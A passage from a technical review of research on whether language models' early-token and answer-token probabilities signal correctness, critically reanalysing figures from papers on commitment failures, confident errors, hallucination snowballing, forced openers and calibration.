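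| Model | Errors | Commitment failures, share of errors | Wrong first token, share of errors | Error rate when concept mass was at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2,671 | 17% | 3.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,262 | 26% | 5.7% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% | 50% |
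| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,054 | 28% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% | 38% |

Commitment failures make up a growing share of errors as models get larger, and the same trend appears with cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often answer wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge. The last column, calculated from the paper's own counts, suggests the opposite. When the right answer had a concept mass of at least 0.2, the smallest Qwen model was wrong 69 per cent of the time and the largest 43 per cent.

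The share rises for two other reasons. Larger models have more opportunities to fail in this way, since the right answer reached 0.2 on 804 questions for the smallest Llama model and on 2,068 for the largest. They also make fewer ordinary errors, in which the right answer had little or no weight. Those fell from 2,158 to 879, so commitment failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

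These failures also occur without post-training. They made up 42 per cent of errors in the base version of Qwen2.5 72B and 41 per cent after post-training. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 40 and 47 per cent. The comparison depends on the cut-off. At 0.1, both base models had higher rates than their instruction-tuned versions, but at 0.4 they had much lower ones (27 against 36 per cent for Qwen, 20 against 37 for Llama). This would be expected if base models more often give the right answer a middling probability, while post-training pushes that probability towards one extreme or the other.

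### Failures that share only a first token

About 80 per cent of the commitment failures began with an accepted token. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. If the model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.9, and then gives "Levine" 0.95 and "Smith" 0.01, the concept mass of Adam Smith is 0.9. But the probability that the model will write "Adam Smith" is only 0.009, so it never gave the right answer any real weight.

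Yeom and colleagues prove that concept mass is close to a model's true probability for an answer if the list of accepted forms is complete and other answers rarely begin with the same tokens. The second condition fails when a wrong answer shares a first name with the right one, because a model that is about to write "Adam Levine" always starts with "Adam", even if the right answer is a different Adam. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that concept mass can't show whether the model is giving weight to the right answer or only to the wrong one in these cases.

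Some of these cases may not be errors. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, roughly 80 per cent of the failures that began with an accepted token also had an accepted second token, which the model was nearly certain of. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model writing "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington". But they marked answers by substring matching, which normally accepts any answer that contains an accepted name, as "George Washington Carver" does. Most of the real cases must therefore be of another kind. For example, a model would produce the same pattern if it wrote "United States" when the list of accepted answers had only "United States of America".

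The results for Qwen3.5 9B also cast doubt on the marking. On 840 questions, the right answer had a concept mass of at least 0.8. That leaves at most 0.2 for any wrong token, so nearly all of these answers must have begun with an accepted token. About 31 per cent were still marked wrong, and these make up almost two fifths of the model's commitment failures.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher accuracy for one of the same models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model correctly answered 75.2 per cent of TriviaQA questions and 50.6 per cent of those from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. Yeom and colleagues got only 36.4 per cent on questions drawn from both datasets. The prompts and the choice of questions may explain part of the gap. But even if all 3,000 of their questions had come from the harder dataset, the difference would amount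 to more than 400 answers, and they counted only 777 commitment failures for this model.

### When the first token is already wrong

In the clean cases, which make up 3 to 10 per cent of errors, the first token can't begin any accepted answer. The number of these cases hardly changes with model size above 3 billion parameters: 157, 178 and 170 for the three larger Llama models, and 128, 128 and 114 for the three larger Qwen models.

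The probability of the wrong token does rise with size in instruction-tuned models. Yeom and colleagues found that in the Qwen models it averaged 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters and rose steadily to 0.57 at 72 billion. In the Llama models it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. It stayed near 0.30 in base models of both families, which suggests that size raises it only in combination with post-training. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model belongs to an older series than the others, so size may not explain the whole rise in Qwen.

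A wrong token can win because the right answer's mass is split, or because the wrong token is stronger than the right answer as a whole. Two ratios separate these routes:

D2 = probability of the right answer's best token / concept mass

D3 = probability of the wrong token / concept mass

For St Basil's Cathedral, D2 is 0.244 / 0.501, or 0.49, because the right answer's most likely token has only about half of that answer's total probability. D3 is 0.312 / 0.501, or 0.62. It divides the wrong token's probability by the same total, so if the right answer's tokens were counted together, the right answer would win when D3 is below 1 and lose when it is above 1.

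| Model | Median D2 | Median D3 | Cases with D2 of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 0.66 | 0.99 | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 1.13 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.81 | 1.13 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 1.45 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 0.76 | 1.11 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.65 | 82% |

In the large instruction-tuned models, the main cause is clearly a wrong token with more probability than the right one. The right answer's probability usually sits on a single token, and the wrong token has about one and a half times as much. Splitting the right answer's probability across several tokens matters more in small models and base models, but the St Basil case is extreme even for them, since their typical D3 is about 1 and their typical D2 is well above 0.49.

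Yeom and colleagues compared 128 clean failures of Qwen3.5 9B with 840 correct responses, all with a concept mass of at least 0.2. The right answer's most probable token averaged only 0.26 in the failures but 0.78 in the correct responses. The abstract presents this as a comparison at matched support, in which failures disperse the mass and correct responses concentrate it. Figures in an appendix weaken this claim, which is one of the paper's main ones. The failures had less concept mass in total, about 0.26 compared with 0.79 in the correct responses, and the most probable token had nearly all of it in both groups. Some gap was also unavoidable, because a token that loses to another can't have a probability above 0.5.

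A more direct measure of splitting is the effective number of tokens that share the mass, which is 1 if a single token has all of it and 2 if two tokens share it equally. The average was 1.31 in the failures and 1.16 in the correct responses, so splitting contributes only slightly to the failures.

The clean failures are also less confident than the phrase "confident error" suggests. In Qwen3.5 9B, the wrong first token had an average probability of 0.44, compared with 0.78 for correct responses, so ranking responses by first-token probability should put most of these errors near the bottom. Even in the largest Qwen model, the average was 0.57, well short of certainty. If the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2 at the first token, a wrong token can have at most 0.8.

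### Choosing by answer instead of by token

If split probability mass were the main problem, a different decoding rule could fix it. The rule would add up the probabilities of tokens that belong to the same answer and choose the answer with the largest total. It would have to group the tokens without the list of accepted forms.

Yeom and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on the fifty most probable tokens. It corrected 2.4 per cent of the clean failures in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and 1.8 per cent in Qwen2.5 72B, or about four and two answers out of 3,000. It corrected a little more in the base versions, 5.7 and 6.7 per cent, or about twelve and eight answers.

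Better grouping might correct more answers. If the rule merged only tokens that differ in spacing or capitalization, for example, it couldn't have combined "Saint" with "C". But D3 is above 1 in more than half of the clean failures in every instruction-tuned model, and no grouping of the right answer's tokens can help in those cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, perfect grouping would therefore correct fewer than 85 of the 3,000 answers. The paper doesn't report how many correct answers the rule would make wrong.

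### Near-certain errors on questions a model can answer

When a wrong first token has a probability of 0.9 or more, the right answer can have a probability of at most 0.1 at that position. Studying such errors therefore requires other evidence that the model could have answered correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first collected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then put a short preamble before the same questions and looked for new errors.

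In one preamble, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass, and contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. Simhi and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. After they discarded doubtful cases, the errors made up 2 to 20 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, dataset and preamble.

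For each model, the confidence cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones still left between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors above it. With the child preamble on TriviaQA, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. For the instruction-tuned model, that is roughly 270 near-certain errors on nearly 18,000 questions it had answered correctly without the preamble. These errors are uncommon, but a confidence score cannot detect them.

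Simhi and colleagues also checked whether these errors were random slips, in which case the two preambles should rarely produce them on the same questions. For each model, they divided the number of questions with a high-confidence error under both preambles by the number with one under at least one preamble. This overlap was 18 to 36 per cent, compared with 3 to 13 per cent for randomly chosen errors. The least confident errors overlapped by 10 to 29 per cent, also more than chance would predict, but in every model the most confident errors overlapped more.

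Here too, some answers marked wrong are arguably correct. One of the paper's six examples asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The accepted answer is June Lockhart, from the original series, but the answer marked wrong, Molly Parker, played the part in the 2018 remake. Another question asks for the measure of the number of species in an area, and the answer marked wrong, "species richness", is the standard term in ecology. Other examples are real mistakes. For instance, Mistral named J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99, as the publisher of a Harry Potter book.

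A text about a student who is trying only to pass may well continue with a wrong answer, so a base model's high confidence in that answer after the Alice and Bob preamble could also be a good prediction of the text. This explanation is less plausible for the child preamble, since nothing in it suggests that the reply should be wrong.

### Where a strong wrong answer comes from

Xu and colleagues asked the questions without adding a preamble, and counted an error as a delusion if the model was more confident in it than it was, on average, in its correct answers. When they measured confidence by the answer's probability, delusions made up 21 to 32 per cent of errors on TriviaQA and 24 to 38 per cent on Natural Questions, across five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

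The average is not a very demanding cut-off, because confidence in correct answers tends to cluster near the top of the scale, and a tail of low values pulls the average below the typical value. The share of errors that count as delusions also depends heavily on how confidence is measured. For Qwen2.5 72B on TriviaQA, it was 23 per cent when the measure was answer probability and 72 per cent when the measure was the probability the model assigned to its answer being true.

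Model size affected delusions much as it affected commitment failures. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, delusions fell from 8.3 to 5.8 per cent of all TriviaQA answers but rose slightly as a share of errors, from 20.8 to 23.4 per cent. A user of the larger model would see fewer confident errors, but a given error would be no easier to detect.

When Xu and colleagues asked models to reconsider their answers, the models kept these high-confidence errors more often than other errors. Fine-tuning a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong also worked less well on these errors.

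Xu and colleagues then trained models on questions about invented entities, so that earlier knowledge could not interfere. Adding false answers to the training data increased high-confidence errors most when the false answers agreed with one another. Scattered false answers made the models less accurate but produced fewer confident errors, presumably because no single wrong answer could gain much probability.

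Some confident errors appeared even when every training answer was correct. For each of these errors, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions whose answer was the one the model wrongly gave. When Xu and colleagues removed the most similar questions and retrained the model, high-confidence errors fell from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of all answers, and total errors fell from 6.8 to 3.8 per cent.

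This suggests how a competing token like "Mos" could become highly probable. A model that has seen many questions about Russian landmarks with the answer "Moscow" may give that answer a high probability for the next such question, regardless of its details. However, the experiment used a small artificial dataset, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much probability the right answer kept.

### Misleading context

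False information in the prompt can have the same effect as a wrong association from training. Useful information reduces confident errors. When Xu and colleagues supplied twenty relevant passages per question, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 69.3 to 88.2 per cent, and its high-confidence errors fell from 7.3 to 2.6 per cent of all answers. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested what happens when the passages are wrong.

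The researchers took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 9B, a model built mainly for Arabic. Each model answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the original passage and 15 times with the false one. The interesting questions are those that a model usually got right on its own but usually got wrong after reading the false passage.

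On the measure that Zhou and colleagues used, all three models became more certain on these questions after reading the passages, and Gemma changed the most. A model that weighed the passage against what it had learned in training should have become less certain. True passages also increased certainty, so you can't tell from a rise in confidence whether the passage was true.

In the paper's introductory example, Qwen2.5 7B was asked who the president of the United States was. For the first token of its answer, it gave "Joe" a logit of 30.6 and the next-highest token 25.9, which makes "Joe" about 98 per cent likely among the five tokens listed. After a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave "Ol" a logit of 45.3 and the next-highest token 32.0, which makes the first token of the false answer more than 99.99 per cent likely.

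The main results are less direct evidence about early-token confidence. Zhou and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the size of the logits, but probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Adding 10 to every logit would lower their measure of uncertainty without changing any probability. They also averaged over the most certain tokens anywhere in the response. A model that copies a name from a passage will be very sure of the later parts of that name, so some of the added certainty may come from copying. Zhou and colleagues show the changes as curves and give no figures for their size.

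Following the passage may not be a mistake. People often give a model a document because they want an answer based on it, and the model can't always tell whether the document is wrong. First-token confidence then mostly reflects how clearly the passage states an answer, which is no evidence that the passage is true.

### After a wrong "yes" or "no"

When a model answers a yes-or-no question, its first token may be the whole answer, and any explanation comes after it. Zhang, Press and colleagues studied what happens when that first token is wrong in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They wrote 500 questions of each of three types: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

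GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 95.7 per cent of the time but was right on only 16.6 per cent of the questions. GPT-3.5 began this way 98.4 per cent of the time and was right on 39.9 per cent. After a wrong answer, both models always went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. When Zhang and colleagues put such claims to the same model in a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent of its false claims as false and GPT-3.5 67 per cent.

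Once a model has answered "No" to a question such as whether a number is prime, the most probable continuation is a reason for "No", even if the model would reject that reason when asked about it alone. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The first token may have been little better than a guess, because testing whether a number is prime takes many steps. Theoretical results they cite imply that a language model of the usual design can't do this calculation for large enough numbers while producing one token.

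So the right answer may have had no particular weight when the model committed to the wrong one. The model could check the claims that came later, but by then the wrong answer was already in the text. Zhang and colleagues did not record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so their experiment can't show whether the wrong first tokens had high probabilities.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because all the questions in each set had the same right answer. Every number in the first set was prime, and the right answer to every question about senators and flights was "No". A model that always favoured one word could score close to 0 or 100 per cent on a set without being able to tell the cases apart. The check on the false claims has a similar weakness. It included no true claims, so the right reply was always "No", and a model that tended to say "No" would appear to recognise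 false claims.

Newer evidence of snowballing comes from *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a 2026 paper that split long answers from Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters into separate claims. A claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.28 in the smallest model and 2.85 in the largest. Some topics are harder than others, which would produce such runs even without snowballing. Among answers that contained both kinds of claim, the effect was smaller but remained, with factors of 1.08 and 1.71. Difficulty can also vary within a topic, so even these figures don't prove that one unsupported claim causes the next.

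Changing the sampling temperature had little effect on the errors that Zhang and colleagues studied, but asking for the reasoning first greatly reduced them. With "Let's think step by step" added to the question, both models answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to 10 per cent or less on prime numbers and 30 per cent or less on flights. The extra steps did not remove the underlying problem, as about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed false claim in their reasoning.

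## What does early confidence show when the answer comes late in the response?

Full sentences and worked solutions usually start with words that aren't part of the answer. The probability of those words may reflect only how the model tends to begin a response. By the time the model reaches the answer, the preceding text may already make one continuation very likely.

### Openers in mathematical solutions

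Kim and No tested whether a solution is less likely to be right when it starts with an unlikely token. For each problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced the response to start with the token at a chosen rank, and let the model write the rest as usual. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the top-ranked token an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth 0.000013. Yet it solved 87.7 per cent of the problems when it started with the top-ranked token and 85.4 per cent when it started with the twentieth. In one example, the nineteenth and twentieth tokens were "Convert" and "Initially", which are both good ways to start a solution.

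Other post-trained models gave similar results. The third column shows how many times more probable the top opener was than the twentieth.

| Model | Problems | Probability ratio | Accuracy, top opener | Accuracy, twentieth opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | GSM8K | 21,000 | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 51,000 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BigMath (harder) | 13,000 | 31.0% | 25.4% |
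| Qwen2.5 72B | GSM8K | 14 million | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | GSM8K | 260,000 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | GSM8K | 3.1 million | 96.7% | 96.6% |

Kim and No reasonably call accuracy nearly flat across openers, given that the openers' probabilities differ by factors of thousands or millions. Some of the drops in accuracy still matter, though. Qwen3.6 27B's error rate rose from 3.6 to 9.9 per cent, and Qwen2.5 7B lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers on BigMath. An opener's probability therefore carries some information about correctness, but far less than its size suggests.

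Different openers lead to different solutions, but these are right about equally often. Kim and No removed the first token from each response and compared the remaining text. Solutions forced to start with the twentieth-ranked opener varied more in meaning than ordinary samples did, and choosing evenly among the top twenty openers produced the most variety.

In Gemma 4 31B, the model's preference among first tokens was a guide to accuracy before instruction tuning but not after. The base model's accuracy fell from 70.0 per cent when the response began with the most likely token to 55.3 per cent when it began with the twentieth most likely. The tuned model favoured its top token much more strongly, with a probability of 0.995, but its accuracy was about 96.6 per cent with either token.

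Tuning did not necessarily damage a useful signal. An unlikely opener may lead a base model to write something other than a solution, while a tuned model may solve the problem however it starts. Also, when a model is right almost 97 per cent of the time, there is little room for one opener to do better than another.

### Comparing openers is not comparing questions

The forced-opener experiments compare different openers for the same problem, while an early-token score used to find errors has to compare different problems. Such a score could work even if the choice of opener made no difference.

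Suppose a model gives its most likely opener a probability of 0.9 on easy problems and 0.5 on hard ones. It solves 95 per cent of the easy problems and 40 per cent of the hard ones, whichever opener it is forced to use. If half the problems are easy, the probability of the most likely opener would still predict correct answers with an AUROC of 0.81, because it is higher on easy problems.

The averages that Kim and No report can't show whether real models behave like this. Gemma's average of 0.995 leaves little room for the probability to vary between problems, but even tiny differences could be informative if they tracked difficulty.

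The training experiments support the narrower claim that unlikely openers are not bad ones. Across four sets of harder problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 43.8 per cent after Kim and No trained it with varied openers, compared with 37.6 per cent after ordinary GRPO. Three of those sets have only 30 or 40 problems each but count as much in the average as the fourth, which has 500. On the set of 500, accuracy rose only from 72.0 to 73.6 per cent. But average accuracy still improved by 3.1 to 5.1 points when Kim and No repeated the training three times on each of three models.

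### Multiple-choice answers that start with a phrase

*Look at the Text* and *My Answer is C* found that, on multiple-choice questions, the most probable answer letter at the first position can differ from the answer the model writes. Rescaling the letter probabilities helps explain how this can happen.

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.98 at the first position, and the four option letters share the remaining 0.02. Of that, B has 0.015 and C has 0.004. After "The correct answer is", the model gives C a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. The total probability that it chooses C is

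0.004 + 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89,

compared with about 0.11 for B. But rescaling the first-token probabilities of the four letters gives B a confidence of 0.75. That figure is correct for the 2 per cent of responses that begin with a letter, and it has little to do with the other 98 per cent.

A low total probability for the letters before rescaling is a warning that the first-token score may not describe the model's actual answer. If the total is close to 1, the model will almost certainly start with a letter, and the score describes the answer it will give. The score describes a response the model will rarely write if the total is only 0.02. Checking the total also helps with questions that a model is likely to refuse, because rescaling always produces a favoured option, even when the model would decline to choose.

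Another solution is to measure the letter's probability where the model gives its answer, much as Karmakar and Chatterjee graded the letter after "Final answer:". The measured letter then matches the written answer, but its probability depends on everything the model wrote before it. If the reasoning has already concluded that C is correct, the model may give C a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning is sound.

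### Answers inside a sentence

Yeom and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 9B to answer factual questions in complete sentences, to find where in a response information about correctness appears. They kept 500 responses that clearly referred to a single answer and marked the commitment step in each by hand. In "The capital of France is Paris", this step is the position of "Paris". They then lined up the responses at this step and measured the probabilities before and after it.

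The concept mass of the right answer was close to zero everywhere except at the commitment step. It predicted correctness best at that step, and no better than chance two or more tokens before it or a few tokens after it. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the information about correctness is concentrated at the commitment step.

Much of this pattern follows from how concept mass works. A model about to write "The capital of France is Paris" gives "Paris" almost no probability immediately after "The", even if it is certain of the answer. Concept mass at that position would be near zero whether the response was right or wrong. The result confirms that researchers must measure concept mass at the right position, but it doesn't show that the model had no earlier information about whether it would answer correctly.

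The probability of the token the model wrote, which is the score a user can compute, did much worse than concept mass. Its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62 throughout the period Yeom and colleagues examined, with no peak at the commitment step. The same model's first-token score had reached an AUROC of about 0.81 on short answers to questions from the same datasets.

One possible explanation is that earlier words had already narrowed down the answer. In an example from the paper, one uncertain token early in the response fixes the subject as Britain, and a later one selects the name "Nicola". By then the model has fewer plausible names to choose from, so the probability of the chosen name no longer includes the uncertainty about the country. Selecting responses with a single clear answer may also have removed some cases in which the model was visibly unsure.

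The answer's probability is sometimes a better guide than this, even when the answer appears inside a sentence. In Orgad and colleagues' tests, the answer-token score for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B reached 0.79 on TriviaQA. The two experiments used different models, prompts and scores, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

### Finding the commitment step

A system that monitors responses would also need to find the commitment step automatically, and choosing the token with the highest entropy would usually miss it. Entropy is usually low while the model completes a phrase and higher when the model has several ways to continue. Averaged over the 500 responses, it peaked at the commitment step. But in individual responses, the highest-entropy token was at the commitment step only 20 per cent of the time, and within one token of it 32 per cent of the time.

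Entropy at the commitment step was also a weak sign of errors. Wrong responses had higher entropy on average, but the values for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily, and the difference was not quite significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.055).

### Conflicting figures for wrong sentences

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the wrong responses. In the main text, the right answer's concept mass at the commitment step averages 0.92 in correct responses and 0.77 in wrong ones. Yeom and colleagues infer that the model often had the right answer available but wrote another. In the appendix, the concept mass in wrong responses is near zero at every step, and they conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

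The average of 0.77 is hard to reconcile with the short-answer results, where only 32 per cent of this model's errors had a concept mass of at least 0.2. Even if those errors all had a concept mass of 1 and the rest had almost 0.2, the average would be only about 0.45. The sentence responses came from a selected sample, so their average could be higher, but such a large difference would need an explanation.

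In wrong responses, the token the model wrote at the commitment step had an average probability of roughly 0.78. If the right answer's concept mass also averaged 0.77, as the main text reports, the two averages would sum to 1.55. The sum for a single response can exceed 1 only if the written token is one of the accepted beginnings of the right answer, so more than half of the wrong responses must have begun the answer with an accepted token. Such a response could be a real mistake, like writing "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith, or a correct answer marked wrong.

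The appendix's figure may also be too low. If the short-answer results also held in the sentence experiment, about a third of the errors would have a concept mass of at least 0.2, although the average could still be as low as 0.06. Until someone resolves the conflict, the sentence experiment is not good evidence that models commonly have the right answer available when they write a wrong one.

### Near-certain answers after faulty reasoning

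When a model writes out its reasoning first, it often gives its final answer a probability close to 1, even when that answer is wrong. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematical word problems. The models wrote their working and then gave a number after a fixed marker, so the researchers could separate the probabilities of the answer tokens from those of the reasoning.

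The table shows four of the models on GSMHard, the hardest set. The whole-response score is the geometric mean of all the token probabilities, which is their product corrected for length.

| Model | Error rate | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 0.725 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 0.622 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.9% | 0.298 | 0.256 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.0% | 0.190 | 0.128 |

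For both Qwen models, the ECE of the answer tokens almost exactly equalled the error rate, the maximum for an overconfident model, and the Llama models were close to it. Qwen3 8B, for example, was wrong on about one problem in five, but its answer tokens had an average probability of about 1.00. The results for the fifth model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, are less informative because it had learned to mark its answers in a different format. Ma and colleagues suspect this mismatch made its accuracy look worse than it was.

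A late answer token has a high probability because that probability is conditional on the reasoning before it. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of writing a derivation that ends in 18 and a 40 per cent chance of writing one that ends in 20. After either derivation, it copies the result into its final answer with a probability of 0.99. The answer token will have a probability of 0.99 in nearly every response, even though about 40 per cent of responses would give 20 as the answer. The uncertainty was in which derivation the model would write, and that was settled before it reached the answer.

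Semantic agreement would detect this uncertainty because it compares several complete responses, which a score taken at the point where a single response commits to an answer can't do. In a long reasoned response, measuring confidence at the answer avoids scoring irrelevant opening words, but the probability there mostly shows whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also kept the reasoning fixed and reran the model with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Each run gave a concentrated distribution over the answer tokens, but the distributions differed between runs. A confidence score based on this disagreement reduced Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.152. The method needs several extra runs, and they had to use labeled examples to choose the dropout rate for each model and dataset.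 Because the reasoning stays fixed, the method also can't show how the answer might have changed if the model had reasoned differently.

### Confidence in the first steps of reasoning

The opening of a response might still distinguish problems that a model will solve from those it won't. Ma and colleagues provide some direct evidence from Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. For each response, they computed the average token probability from the beginning up to each point, and compared these averages between right and wrong responses.

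The curves for right and wrong answers overlapped at the start. Later, average probability tended to rise in responses that ended in the right answer and fall in those that ended in a wrong one. Ma and colleagues attribute the early overlap to the similar phrases with which many responses begin. Unlike the forced-opener experiments, this study compares responses to different problems, which is closer to how someone would use an early-token score. The overlap suggests that the opening of a solution contains little information about whether the answer will be right, at least for this model and dataset.

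The evidence is limited to average curves, which can overlap even if a better score could distinguish some individual responses. The lower ECE of the whole-response scores doesn't prove that they rank answers better, because lowering every near-certain probability would also have reduced Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on GSMHard. The separation of the curves is better evidence that the later reasoning contains a useful signal.

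The early signal may be weak partly because the model hasn't yet found the answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning responses at successive points, asked the model for its answer and measured the probability of the correct one. This probability often jumped partway through the response instead of growing steadily. Before the jump, the correct answer still had a low probability, so the model's confidence could hardly have been confidence in that answer, though it could have reflected how difficult the problem looked.

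### Forks in the reasoning

Models are much less certain about some tokens in the middle of the reasoning than about the opener. Yeom and colleagues cite *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Yu and colleagues, which reports that about 20 per cent of tokens in chain-of-thought reasoning have high entropy. The paper calls these "forking tokens" because they determine which path the reasoning takes. Most other tokens follow fairly predictably from the text before them.

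High entropy at a fork doesn't necessarily mean the model is likely to make a mistake. A model might give two methods a probability of 0.5 each and solve the problem equally well with either. It might also make an arithmetic error at a token it gives a probability of 0.99. How useful entropy is for detecting errors depends on how often the possible continuations lead to different final answers.

Besides varying the opener, Kim and No tried sampling uniformly from the top twenty tokens at the highest-entropy position among the first 64. After training on the resulting solutions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 85.4 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 86.3 per cent when the same method was applied at the opener and 84.5 per cent with ordinary GRPO. These differences are small, but they provide no evidence that the most uncertain position is the best place to look for alternative solutions.

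### "Wait" and "Therefore"

Words that mark a change or a conclusion in the reasoning are also associated with correct answers. Hwang and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering on competition mathematics, other mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They recorded the probability of each possible token at the start of every new paragraph, then compared these probabilities between responses with right and wrong final answers.

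In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" had an average probability of 15.4 per cent at these positions in right responses and 25.8 per cent in wrong ones. The table covers three other words and includes results for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model of the same size.

| First word of a paragraph | DeepSeek distilled, right | DeepSeek distilled, wrong | QwQ, right | QwQ, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
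| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| The | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.5% |

"Therefore" was more probable in correct responses and "Alternatively" in wrong ones. "The" was more probable in correct responses from one model and in wrong responses from the other. Hwang and colleagues found that the most informative words were similar in distilled DeepSeek models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters but differed between models with different training. A score based on these words would therefore need to be set up separately for each kind of model.

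Problem difficulty could explain much of the association between "Wait" and wrong answers. A model is more likely both to reconsider its work and to get the answer wrong on a hard problem, so "Wait" could be common in wrong responses even if it never causes an error. Comparing right and wrong responses to the same problem would better test whether "Wait" provides information beyond the problem's difficulty.

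Suppressing the words associated with wrong answers can make a model less accurate. When Hwang and colleagues did this, average accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent in the distilled DeepSeek model and from 74.7 to 70.1 per cent in QwQ. This may be because the words help the model reconsider mistakes. In s1.1-32B, a model trained on only about 1,000 examples of reasoning, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2 to 71.2 per cent.

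The meaning of "Wait" also depends on where it appears. Before the jump in the correct answer's probability, it usually introduces another attempt or a change of direction. After the jump, it tends to introduce a check of an answer the model has already found. The distilled DeepSeek model used "Wait" less often before the jump than s1.1-32B did, but the correct answer's probability was about four times as likely to rise by more than 80 percentage points after each use.

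Hwang and colleagues also combined the words into a score by taking the probability of words associated with right answers and subtracting the probability of words associated with wrong ones. This score had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 with the models' stated confidence. But two of the four rank correlations were exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers compared averages for a few confidence levels instead of individual responses. The correlations therefore don't show how well the score would work on a single response.

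In a more practical test, Hwang and colleagues used the score to choose among 32 responses to each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They discarded the lowest-scoring fifth of responses and combined the rest. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, accuracy stayed at 60.0 per cent for the distilled DeepSeek model and rose from 63.3 to 70.0 per cent for QwQ and from 53.3 to 56.7 per cent for s1.1-32B. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to two problems for QwQ and one for s1.1-32B. The score may also work less well on new problems, because the researchers had identified the informative words partly on AIME 2024.

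## What can calibration methods repair, and what can they not?

If a model's answers at 0.97 confidence are right only 80 per cent of the time, users could treat 0.97 as 0.80. Calibration methods make this correction systematically. The standard one, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a temperature before softmax, just as sampling does. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes the two uses. People usually set the temperature for text generation by hand to make the output more or less varied, whereas an algorithm learns the temperature for calibration from answers labelled right or wrong. The learned temperature needs to change only the reported confidence, so the model can still generate its answers at any other temperature.

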